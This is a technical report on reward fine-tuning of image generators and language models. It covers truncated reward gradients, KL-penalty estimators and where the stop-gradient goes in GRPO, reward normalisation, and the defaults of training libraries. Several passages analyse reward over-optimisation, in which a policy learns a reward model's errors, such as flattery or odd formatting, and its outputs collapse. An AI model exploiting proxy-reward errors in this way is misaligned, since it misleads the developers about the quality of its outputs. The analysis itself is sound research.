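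A small step along the truncated gradient can still raise the reward substantially when the exact gradient is almost perpendicular to it, provided the exact gradient is long enough. If the exact gradient is 100 times as long as the truncated one and 89° away from it, the step raises the reward 1.7 times as fast as it would if the truncated gradient were exact. DRaFT-1 raised the learned rewards in Clark and colleagues' experiments, so the dropped terms did not reverse its overall effect there, but this needs to be checked for each new reward.

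### How many steps to keep

The best number of steps depends on whether the limit is compute, memory or final quality. Clark and colleagues trained an image generator to score higher on HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward came from a frozen vision-language model that answered questions about whether each video matched its prompt, looked good and obeyed physics. Training raised the probability of a set of reference answers, and a separate benchmark, VBench-2.0, measured video quality.

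| Steps kept, K | HPSv2 score, images (T = 50) | VBench-2.0 score, videos (T = 25) | Peak memory per GPU, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.270 | 52.99 | – |
| 1 | 0.347 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | – | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | – | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | – | 55.38 | 75 GB |
| 5 | 0.350 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.343 | – | – |
| 30 | 0.312 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.303 | – | – |

Clark and colleagues concluded that K = 1 gives the most reward for the compute, while the video scores rise up to K = 4. These findings are compatible, since the images also scored slightly higher at K = 5 than at K = 1 after the same number of updates. But by the compute rule above, each update at K = 5 takes about 25% more compute, because it needs four more backward passes and checkpointing. A run with K = 1 can use the saved compute for extra updates.

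The video experiment also covers only the range in which the image scores rise. Each extra step added about 6 GB of memory. At that rate, backpropagating through all 25 steps would take about 200 GB, and the GPUs had 80 GB. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that K = 10 would be better still, and the image results suggest that at some point the instability of the longer chain outweighs the benefit of the extra terms.

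Training with K = 1 raised the video generator's VBench-2.0 score by only 0.17, less than the standard deviation of 0.26 across three repeated runs at K = 4. The gain of 0.33 from K = 3 to K = 4 is also close to this noise. The results may differ from those for images partly because the images were scored with HPSv2, the reward that their training maximised, whereas VBench-2.0 was not part of the video training. At K = 1, the video generator could have learned to satisfy the vision-language model without improving on the benchmark.

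The kind of reward also matters, because early denoising steps set the layout of a picture and late ones fill in detail. Wu and colleagues compared methods on seven rewards, giving each method two hours on four GPUs. The scores were close on a later version of HPSv2, with 40.6 for DRTune, 39.4 for the best version of ReFL and 39.0 for DRaFT-LV. But on a reward for symmetry, which compares a picture with its mirror image, DRTune reduced the asymmetry to 0.055, and no other method got below 0.72.

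An equal time budget puts DRaFT-10 and AlignProp at a disadvantage because their updates are slow. But ReFL and DRaFT-LV are fast and also failed on symmetry, so the failures more likely came from leaving out the early steps. Adding DRTune's stop-gradient to AlignProp roughly halved the number of updates it needed to reach a similar reward. Full backpropagation did not learn at all in this set-up until Wu and colleagues added the same stop-gradient. A biased gradient that reached every part of the chain was therefore more useful than the exact gradient, which was too unstable to learn from. Wu and colleagues also found that training about a tenth of the steps worked well for chains of 20 to 50 steps.

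### A KL penalty with the wrong optimum

Even an exact gradient can train an image generator toward the wrong distribution if the KL penalty does not measure what the developer intended. The usual target is the closed-form optimum from the first section, which multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the result. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the tilted distribution and proves that a common way of adding the penalty leads to a different one.

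The difficulty comes from the starting noise. Developers cannot easily compute the probability of a finished image, so they penalise changes in the whole path from noise to image. Fine-tuning alters the denoising steps along this path, but the starting noise still comes from the same normal distribution. Taking β = 1, the best policy under such a penalty is

p(x_T, x_0) = p_base(x_T, x_0) · exp(r(x_0)) / Z(x_T),

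where p_base is the original generator and Z(x_T) is its average of exp(r) over the images that it makes from that starting noise. In the tilted distribution, Z would be a single constant. Here it varies with x_T, so noise that usually leads to good images gets no larger share than noise that usually leads to bad ones.

Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a good image 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Good images have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. The original generator makes good images half the time, and the tilted distribution would raise this to 73%. With the penalty on paths, the share of good images rises to 96% for the first half of the noises and 23% for the second, which averages to only 60%.

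The error is greatest when the sampler adds no fresh noise. Each starting noise then leads to exactly one image, so Z(x_T) equals exp(r(x_0)) and cancels the reward. The optimum is the original generator, so fine-tuning should change nothing. In practice it does change the generator, because the code uses a finite substitute for the KL divergence. Clark and colleagues, for instance, penalised the squared difference between the old and new noise predictions at the last step. Such a penalty limits how much the generator changes, but it does not guarantee that training ends at the tilted distribution.

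Domingo-Enrich and colleagues correct the objective with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds fresh noise during fine-tuning at the level that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. A sampler that runs the original noising process exactly in reverse is memoryless, because that process erases the image completely. With a memoryless schedule, Z(x_T) is the same for every starting noise, so the optimum is the tilted distribution. In the example, every starting noise would lead to a good image half the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time afterward.

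"Adjoint Matching" introduces a training algorithm of the same name that turns the optimisation into a least-squares regression. The paper reports that the algorithm produced more realistic images than existing methods and matched prompts more closely, while also scoring well on reward models not used in training and keeping its outputs varied. The paper's noise schedule corrects the objective but not the gradient, so combining it with a truncated gradient would still leave the truncation bias.

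### Lost diversity and over-optimised images

Image generators trained on a reward often end up making nearly identical pictures. When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts, the images improved at first and then became very similar. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) tracked the change during ReFL training. As the preference score rose, three measures of diversity got worse, the faces grew alike, and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

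Much of the gain in score is also specific to the reward model. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when trained on that reward with the benchmark's own training prompts. Training on a different set of prompts gave 83% of this gain, but training on PickScore, another model of human preferences, gave only 23%. The two reward models may measure different qualities, so over-optimisation may not explain all of the shortfall with PickScore.

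Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficiencies in the reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that the objective causes it. The average score is highest when every output has the highest possible score. If one image scores best for a prompt, a generator that maximises the expected reward must therefore produce that image every time, even if the reward model is perfect. In Clark and colleagues' tests, randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic scorer did not prevent the collapse. Jena and colleagues explain that disabling units creates a new average reward with its own best image.

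The argument is correct about the optimum, and it describes the same limit as the first section, where β goes to zero. If two equally likely images score 1.00 and 0.99, the optimal generator without a penalty always makes the first. With β = 0.01, it makes the first 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 52% of the time. The two-step example also supports the argument, since without a penalty the truncated gradient in the favourable case led to the same end point as the exact one.

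However, Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean the loss of variety, which is a separate problem from a gap between proxy and true reward. Their proof does not rule out such a gap. Even a perfect reward would lead to one excellent picture per prompt, and with a flawed reward that one picture may be garish. The proof also describes a limit that real runs rarely reach. How fast variety disappears before that limit can depend on the reward, the gradient and the number of updates.

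The video experiments suggest that the choice of reward makes a large difference at this stage. The untrained generator had a VBench-2.0 diversity score of 58.6. Reward backpropagation reduced it to 29.5 with PickScore and to 52.4 with VideoAlign, a reward model for videos, but raised it to 64.4 with the vision-language model's answers. The VideoAlign and vision-language runs used the same kind of truncated gradient, so truncation alone cannot explain the drops in diversity. The vision-language reward also compared some aspects of each video with a real one, and without those comparisons the overall score barely rose above the untrained generator's. The vision-language run still collapsed after about 3,000 updates.

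Policy-gradient training, which never differentiates the reward model, can also make outputs less varied. *Explore or Converge?* attributes this to "reward backpropagation", by which it means assigning the final score to every denoising step, not computing a pathwise gradient.

Truncation may still contribute to the problem, because a stop-gradient does not keep the early steps from changing. All steps share the same weights, so an update computed from the last step also alters how the generator lays out a picture. Clark and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained through only the last few steps, then generated images with the matrices active for only part of the chain. The images changed substantially only when the matrices were active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. The truncated gradient omits the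 terms that would measure these effects on the early steps, so training can change the composition of images without any signal about whether the change helps.

Sorokin and colleagues found the same spillover with ReFL and used it to recover some of the lost variety. They ran the original generator for the first 10 of 40 steps and the reward-trained one for the other 30, which gave noticeably more varied images of similar quality. Switching later lowered quality, because the reward-trained generator had learned to make many of its improvements early. They then changed the training so that it usually started from a real image with some noise added, which forced the generator to make its improvements late. After this change, the reward-trained generator needed to run for only 10 steps to reach comparable quality.

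Other remedies restrain the generator at every step. Clark and colleagues found that multiplying the LoRA matrices by a number below 1 worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping, and it needs no retraining. A KL penalty requires a separate run for each weight, and each run took Jena and colleagues 32 GPU-hours. The best weight ranged from 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 10 for the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Jena and colleagues argue that both LoRA scaling and the KL penalty restrict the late steps unnecessarily, since the early steps decide which kinds of image appear. Their alternative follows the original generator closely at first and gradually shifts to the reward-trained one. It improved both variety and quality in their user study.

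## Where the stop-gradient goes in the KL penalty

The KL penalty is easier to estimate for a language model than for an image generator, because a language model computes the exact probability of every text it writes. A program only has to sample texts and compare their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. But the position of the stop-gradient determines how much of the estimate's gradient reaches the policy. Depending on that position, the same coefficient β can enforce the intended penalty, a different penalty, no penalty, or one that drives the policy away from the reference.

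### Three estimators and two placements

For a sampled output y, let δ = log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y). This log-ratio is positive when the policy produces y more often than the reference policy does. The three common estimators of the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), are

k1 = δ,  k2 = δ²/2,  k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ.

The average of k1 over the policy's outputs is the reverse KL by definition, although individual values can be negative. k3 is k1 plus e^(−δ) − 1, a term that averages to zero because e^(−δ) is the ratio π_ref/π_θ. k3 therefore has the same average as k1, but it is never negative and usually varies less. The average of k2 only approximates the KL. In simulations in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025), k2 had smaller errors than k1 with few samples, but its error stopped shrinking as the number of samples increased.

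An implementation can subtract βk from the reward, behind a stop-gradient, and let the score-function estimator supply the penalty's gradient, or it can add βk to the loss and differentiate it directly. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO uses k3 in the loss, while two other score-function methods, REINFORCE++ and RLOO, use k1 in the reward. Liu (2025) argues in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* for choosing between such implementations based on their gradients.

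The product rule from the first section shows what each placement omits:

∇E[k] = E[k · ∇log π_θ] + E[∇k].

Placing the KL estimate k in the reward keeps only the E[k · ∇log π_θ] term of the gradient of E[k], and placing it in the loss keeps only the E[∇k] term. An accurate estimate of the KL can therefore still give the wrong gradient.

### The penalty that each combination enforces

The gradient of k1 is ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero. Placing k1 in the reward omits this term, so it still gives the exact reverse-KL gradient. If k1 is in the loss instead, there is no penalty on average, and a larger β only adds noise. For the two-answer policy at p = 0.2, the noise per sample has a standard deviation of 0.4β. At β = 1, that is 2.5 times the reward gradient of 0.16.

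The gradient of k3 is (1 − e^(−δ)) · ∇log π_θ. The first part again averages to zero, which leaves

−E_π[ (π_ref/π_θ) · ∇log π_θ ] = −E_ref[ ∇log π_θ ] = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

In the loss, k3 therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos, who call this direction "reverse", point out that the penalty arises by accident. All of its restraint on the policy comes from the term e^(−δ) − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the penalty's gradient by λ.

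Putting k3 in the reward gives the exact gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, so the effective penalty is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). Close to the reference, the two divergences almost cancel. If the policy stops producing something that the reference produces, the forward KL goes to infinity and the penalty becomes an unlimited bonus for collapse. This happens because k3 is positive both for outputs that have become more common and for outputs that have become rarer. Using it in the reward therefore penalizes outputs that have become rare, which makes them rarer still and increases k3 further.

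The gradient of k2 is δ · ∇log π_θ, so using k2 in the loss gives the exact reverse-KL gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself. Using k2 in the reward gives a gradient that matches neither the reverse nor the forward KL.

The following values are for the two-answer policy with a reference probability of 0.2. A positive value means the logit moves back towards the reference, and a negative value means it moves further away.

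| Estimator and placement | Penalty that the average update follows | Gradient at p = 0.5 | Gradient at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.347 | 0.206 |
| k1 in the loss | None | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the reward | Neither KL | 0.077 | −0.125 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 0.347 | 0.206 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.047 | −0.544 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.300 | 0.750 |

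### How a 1% answer reaches 7% or 51%

In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive GRPO's stationary policies. In one case, a prompt has two possible answers and GRPO samples outputs in pairs. As an example, the reference policy might choose the better answer with probability 0.01, while the reward always favours that answer. GRPO subtracts the pair's mean reward from each reward and divides by the pair's standard deviation, so when the two outputs differ, the better one gets +1 and the other −1, however large the difference in their rewards. The average reward gradient with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the current policy's probability of choosing the better answer. This is the same gradient as for unnormalised rewards of 1 and 0.

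Training with the exact reverse-KL gradient raises the logit by 1/β, as in the first section. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4. Odds of 1 to 99 become 7.4 to 99, so the better answer ends up with probability 0.07.

With k3 in the loss, training stops where the reward gradient equals β times the forward-KL gradient:

p(1 − p) = β(p − 0.01).

The solution is p = 0.51.

The two divergences differ so much here because the reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs and the forward KL over the reference's. At p = 0.51, about half of the policy's outputs are an answer that has become 51 times as common, and the logarithm of 51 is 3.9. The other answer makes up 99% of the reference's outputs, but it has only halved in frequency, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. The reverse KL is therefore 1.66 and the forward KL 0.66, after including the smaller contribution from the remaining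 answer in each case.

The GRPO policy does worse on the stated objective than the untrained reference policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, its objective is 0.51 − 0.5 × 1.66 = −0.32, compared with 0.01 for the reference policy and 0.03 for the optimum.

The error depends strongly on how common the favoured answer was to begin with:

| Reference probability | Exact reverse-KL penalty | k3 in the loss |
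|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.50 |

The results agree almost perfectly at 0.2, the value in this report's running example, so testing only that value would not reveal the problem. Putting k3 in the loss is the more cautious choice for common answers, but it hardly restrains the policy for rare ones.

Vojnovic and Yun prove that the favoured answer's probability is at least 1 − β/γ for any nonzero reference probability, however small. γ is the chance that the answer wins a comparison minus the chance that it loses, and it equals 1 for deterministic rewards. They mention a default of β = 0.04 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, which gives a minimum of 0.96 when γ = 1.

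Some analyses of GRPO don't use the gradient that the code computes. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) writes the penalty as the exact reverse KL and finds that the policy is the reference multiplied by an exponential. That result holds for the objective as written, but not for an update that differentiates k3.

### When the reward model's favourite is an error

The gap between 7% and 51% matters most when the reward model is wrong. If it has overrated the 1% answer, the mistake appears in about half of the outputs under GRPO's penalty, rather than the 7% that the intended penalty would have allowed. GRPO's penalty does help when the answer really is better, because the policy then produces it more often.

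The same thing happens with any number of possible outputs. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward-KL penalty as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one and is larger than every score. Suppose one output scores at least g above all the others. Each of the others then gets at most β/g times its reference probability, so together they get at most β/g. The favourite gets everything else, at least 1 − β/g. At β = 0.5, a lead of 1 is enough to give it half of all outputs, even if the reference produced it once in a million samples. Under the exact penalty, a one-in-a-million output would need a lead of β · log(1,000,000) ≈ 6.9.

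With the reverse KL, an output therefore needs a higher score the rarer it is under the reference policy. This is useful protection if the reward model is least reliable on texts unlike those that people compared. For example, strings of flattery or odd formatting may score well because the comparisons contained few of them. Putting k3 in the loss removes most of this protection, even though β in the configuration file is unchanged.

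A real run may stop long before it reaches these end points. The policy first has to sample the rare output, and if the output's probability is one in a million, most runs never will. The two penalties also have almost the same gradient when the policy is near the reference, so early training looks similar under both. The difference appears after the policy starts producing the output regularly.

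### Penalties on tokens and on whole sequences

Vojnovic and Yun treat an answer as a single choice, but training code usually computes the estimator for each token and adds up the results. This changes the end point again, because the choice of one token affects how far the later tokens diverge from the reference. For k2 in the loss, the distinction decides whether the gradient is exact. Squaring the log-ratio of the whole sequence gives

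(Σ_t δ_t) · Σ_t ∇log π_t,

which averages to the exact gradient. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately gives Σ_t δ_t · ∇log π_t. This omits the products of each token's gradient with the log-ratios of later tokens, so no token pays for the divergence that it leads to.

Splitting the 1% answer into two tokens shows the effect. The reference assigns probability 0.1 to the right first token and, after that token, 0.1 to the right second token. The complete answer earns a reward of 1, every other output earns 0, and β is 0.5.

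| Penalty | Final probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.07 |
| k2 in the loss, token by token | 0.10 |
| k3 in the loss, token by token | 0.22 |
| k3 in the loss, whole sequence | 0.51 |

The 51% figure therefore overstates the effect when an answer's rarity is spread over several tokens, but applies in full when a single unusual token makes the answer rare.

Applying k3 to each token in the loss doesn't give the gradient of the sequence-level forward KL either. It compares the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference in the forward direction, but on prefixes sampled from the policy, whereas the sequence-level forward KL would use prefixes sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos note that the resulting gradient does not match even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

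k1 in the reward avoids the problem if the code credits each token with the penalties on all the tokens that come after it. Penalties on earlier tokens average to zero, so leaving them out reduces the noise without adding bias. If the code instead gives each token only its own penalty, the result is the same as for token-level k2 in the loss.

Tang and Munos tested these variants by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one on mathematics prompts. The only objective was to reduce the reverse KL between the models, with no reward. Token-level k2 reduced it steadily, but k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The sequence-level gradient reduced it faster than any token-level version, and both methods they tried for lowering its variance helped further.

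### Experiments with verifiable rewards

The difference between k3 in the loss and the exact gradient can disappear when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer and β = 0.001. The two methods gave similar rewards at the same KL. Tang and Munos suggest this is because the two KL directions are nearly equal for similar distributions. With k1 in the loss, the policy moved further from the reference for the same reward, as one would expect without a penalty.

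Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using samples from the current policy and β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested the k1 and k3 estimators of the KL divergence, each in the reward and in the loss. A program checked the final answers, so the experiments used no learned reward model.

Each combination behaved much as its gradient would suggest:

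- **k1 in the loss** was often unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and stable at 0.05, where it performed about as well as with no penalty. The paper describes Qwen's run at 0.1 as unstable in one place and stable in another.
- **k3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse for both models at every β.
- **k3 in the loss** was stable.
- **k1 in the reward** was also stable and gave better final models than k3 in the loss.

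At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the science questions. These are relative improvements, not percentage points.

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The unlimited bonus derived above is a more specific explanation, because the bonus grows with β. Suppose there are two answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.2. The average update then drives p, the policy's probability of the first answer, to 1 for any β below about 5.

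They also tried putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the exact gradient. With Qwen at β = 0.1, k1 in both places, k3 in both places and k1 in the reward alone performed similarly, and all three beat k3 in the loss. For a single token, the two k3 terms add up to δ · ∇log π_θ in every sample, which is the same gradient that k1 in the reward gives, so using k3 in both places doesn't reduce the variance at that level.

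The benchmark gains don't prove that the reverse KL is the better penalty, because the two penalties can restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β. At p = 0.95 in the table of gradients, k3 in the loss pulls the policy back more than three times as hard as the exact penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a smaller β gave better results with both stable combinations, so k1 in the reward may have scored higher partly because it restrained the policy less. Comparing the two at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did, would separate the effect of the penalty's direction from that of its strength.

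The study also does not test the main danger of the 51% result, which is that with a learned reward model, weaker restraint could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It uses verifiable rewards, and a program that checks answers makes few of the errors that the KL penalty protects against. In a further experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Shah and colleagues got the best results with no KL penalty.

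### Samples from an older policy

The results so far for average gradients assume that the samples come from the current policy. Developers often split a large batch into several updates, or let one group of machines generate text while another trains. Most samples then come from an older copy of the policy, π_old, and the average gradients change.

k1 in the loss becomes actively harmful. The average of ∇log π_θ over old samples is no longer zero but −∇KL(π_old ‖ π_θ). Descending the loss therefore increases the distance between the current policy and the one that wrote the samples. Put simply, the optimiser can lower k1 by making the sampled texts less likely, and nothing stops it.

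*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in an experiment that placed each estimator in the loss for a diffusion language model. With k1, the KL estimate fell far below zero, although the true KL is never negative, and the gradients grew out of control. k3 produced gradient spikes, while k2 stayed stable. The exponential in k3 is a likely cause of the spikes. If a sequence's log-probability falls 10 below the reference's, k3 multiplies the gradient of that log-probability by about 22,000, while k2 multiplies it by only 10.

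*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same weakness in k3 at the token level. When the policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference does, the gradient raises that token's probability with an unbounded weight. The paper reports that these noisy updates accumulate and degrade the quality of later samples. Its correction multiplies k3 by the importance ratio π_θ/π_old before differentiating, and Vojnovic and Yun propose the same change.

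The ratio compensates for the older samples, but it also repairs the gradient when the samples are new. On the first update after sampling, the ratio equals 1, yet its derivative is ∇log π_θ. Differentiating the product therefore restores the term that the loss placement drops:

∇[ (π_θ/π_old) · k3 ] = (π_θ/π_old) · δ · ∇log π_θ.

A stop-gradient on the ratio would remove that term again without changing the loss's value. In the single-choice example, the correction brings GRPO's 51% back to 7%. DeepSeek-AI applies the correction to each token separately, so it still ignores a token's effect on later divergence, and the beginnings of the texts still come from the older policy. Shah and colleagues warn that a ratio for the whole sequence would remove this bias but could have very high variance in long texts.

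Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive the weights that the different estimators and KL directions need with older samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, called k3+, with the code

k2 − sg[k2] + sg[k3].

This estimator has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. Using it instead of k2 improves the KL figure in the training log but has no effect on the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also notes that k2's gradient becomes biased with older samples, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3.

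As the second section explained, a biased gradient can still leave the optimum unchanged. At the exact optimum, r(y) − βδ(y) equals β log Z for every output. If the code subtracts βk1 for the whole sequence from the reward before computing the group's baseline, every sample's advantage at that policy is zero, and so is the update, whichever policy generated the samples. Older samples therefore don't move the optimum, though training may not reach it. The argument fails if the code computes the baseline from the rewards alone. Tang and Munos cite a related result that, with samples from another policy, a squared penalty on the log-ratio is the only one that preserves the optimal policy.

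Shah and colleagues found that the ranking of the estimators did not change with older samples. They trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game at β = 0.005 with three levels of delay between sampling and training. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. A penalty that was unnecessary with fresh samples therefore became useful for stability with older ones, even though none of the four gradients was exact.

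### Defaults in training libraries

Many GRPO runs now have no KL penalty unless the developer adds one. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a default of β = 0 for its GRPO trainer, compared with the 0.04 that Vojnovic and Yun mention. A Hugging Face example for reasoning tasks sets β to 0.001. TRL's *Paper Index* lists an option, `use_bias_correction_kl`, that is off by default and has an effect only if β is above zero.

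In version 0.4.1 of verl, another widely used library, the KL loss is also off by default. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to switch it on for GRPO, with a default coefficient of 0.001. They can then choose k1, k2, k3, the absolute value of δ, or an option called "full". With k1, the run reports a KL loss but has no penalty on average. Choosing the absolute value minimizes another objective, the sum over all outputs of |π_θ(y) − π_ref(y)|.

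To get k1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues recommend these settings:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

A default KL penalty of zero suits tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, where DeepSeek-AI also found that a weak penalty or none could work better. The same default is risky with a learned reward model, because a developer who copies a mathematics recipe removes the only term that keeps the policy near the reference.

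## Clipping, reward normalisation and stale samples

Without a KL penalty, only the policy-gradient update itself limits how far a batch can move the policy. Most implementations rescale the rewards, ignore the gradients of some tokens and reuse samples from an older policy. Developers usually adopt these steps to make training steadier, but some of the steps also change which policy the run ends with.

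### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO samples a group of G outputs for each prompt and defines each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Subtracting the mean only multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, because the mean includes the output's own reward, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

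Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for rewards of 1 and 0. If k of the G outputs are correct, the rewards have standard deviation s = √(k(G − k))/G, and the update is

s · (average ∇log π_θ of the correct outputs − average ∇log π_θ of the incorrect ones).

Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by s, has a multiplier of s² instead of s. When one of eight outputs is correct, this multiplier is 44% as large as when four are correct. With the division, it is 66% as large.

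Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, in the limit of large groups, the division makes the average update ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success probability. This is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), which replaces p as the objective. A small gain in success therefore counts five times as much on a prompt with p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 as on one with p = 0.5.

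Normalisation does not change the optimum for a single prompt, because 2 arcsin(√p) rises whenever the success rate p does. Davis and Recht add that a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly has the same optimum under either p or 2 arcsin(√p). The end points differ when prompts compete for the same parameters. Suppose a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets the success rate to 0.5 + 0.2θ on medium prompts and 0.11 − 0.1θ on equally common hard ones. The exact gradient moves θ to 1, where the success rates are 0.70 and 0.01. The normalised gradient stops at θ ≈ 0.45, where they are 0.59 and 0.065. This keeps some ability on the hard prompts but lowers average accuracy from 36% to 33%. A developer might want that result, but the stated objective is average accuracy. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer 2 arcsin(√p) or any similar function to p itself.

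Real groups are finite, and the distortion depends on their size. With pairs, the division merely doubles every update, which is why the pairwise example in the previous section had the same reward gradient as unnormalised rewards. With groups of eight, a prompt at p = 0.05 gets 54% of the gradient it would get with a very large group, and Bay and Yearick calculate that it would need 69 samples to get 95%. Most of the shortfall comes from groups whose outputs are all wrong, which contribute no gradient. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more prompts.

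Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The division raised the share of gradient weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Of the groups of eight, 44% gave no signal. In a simulated run with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulated prompts were simple right-or-wrong choices without text or a learned reward, so the run supports the division only where the rewards are reliable.

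*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that GRPO gives hard prompts too little weight. The two claims use different baselines. At p = 0.01, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is 0.01 without the division and 0.10 with it, while training directly on the correct answer would give 0.99. With the division, hard prompts therefore get more weight than under the exact policy gradient but less than under supervised learning.

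### A weaker KL penalty

If the code divides the rewards by their standard deviation s but not the KL penalty, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that in large groups its effective weight is βs instead of β. For rewards of 1 and 0, s is at most 0.5, and it falls towards zero as the policy settles on one answer. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the policy's answers already vary little.

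Take the 1% answer from the previous section, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the alternative. Training from the reference policy ends at these probabilities:

| Penalty | Reward | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | Not divided | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Exact reverse KL | Divided, large groups | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| k3 in the loss | Not divided | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| k3 in the loss | Divided, large groups | 0.80 | 0.92 |

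At β = 0.3, the exact penalty with divided rewards never balances the reward. Past p = 0.5, each rise in p lowers s, which weakens the penalty and allows p to rise further. Even at β = 0.5, the balance at p = 0.38 is only local, and if noise pushes p above about 0.91, it continues to 1. Vojnovic and Yun also find that combining the exact penalty with divided rewards can give more than one solution.

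A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward *before* the division. The division then rescales both parts equally, and the update is still zero at the optimum, for the reason given in the previous section. But near the optimum, the division magnifies the small remaining differences in penalised reward. For the two-answer policy with large groups, the average update has size √(p(1 − p)) right up to the optimum and reverses direction past it, so the policy jitters around the optimum by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

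### Learned rewards with a small spread

With a learned reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn small scoring errors into a large part of the update. Suppose the scores of the outputs to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2.0 and those of another 0.05. GRPO multiplies the first set by 0.5 and the second by 20, so both end with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward model's typical error is about 0.05, the differences within the second set may be entirely error, but they influence the policy as much as those within the first, which are nearly all signal.

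These errors do not average out over a run, because a frozen reward model gives the same text the same score every time. The policy can therefore learn the reward model's mistakes as reliably as real preferences. The KL penalty offers little protection on the second prompt, where its effective weight is only 0.05β. Suppose β = 0.1 and one output's reward is 0.1 (two standard deviations) higher than another's. Without the division, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output over the other by e, or about 2.7. With the division and a fixed standard deviation, the factor is e²⁰, nearly 500 million.

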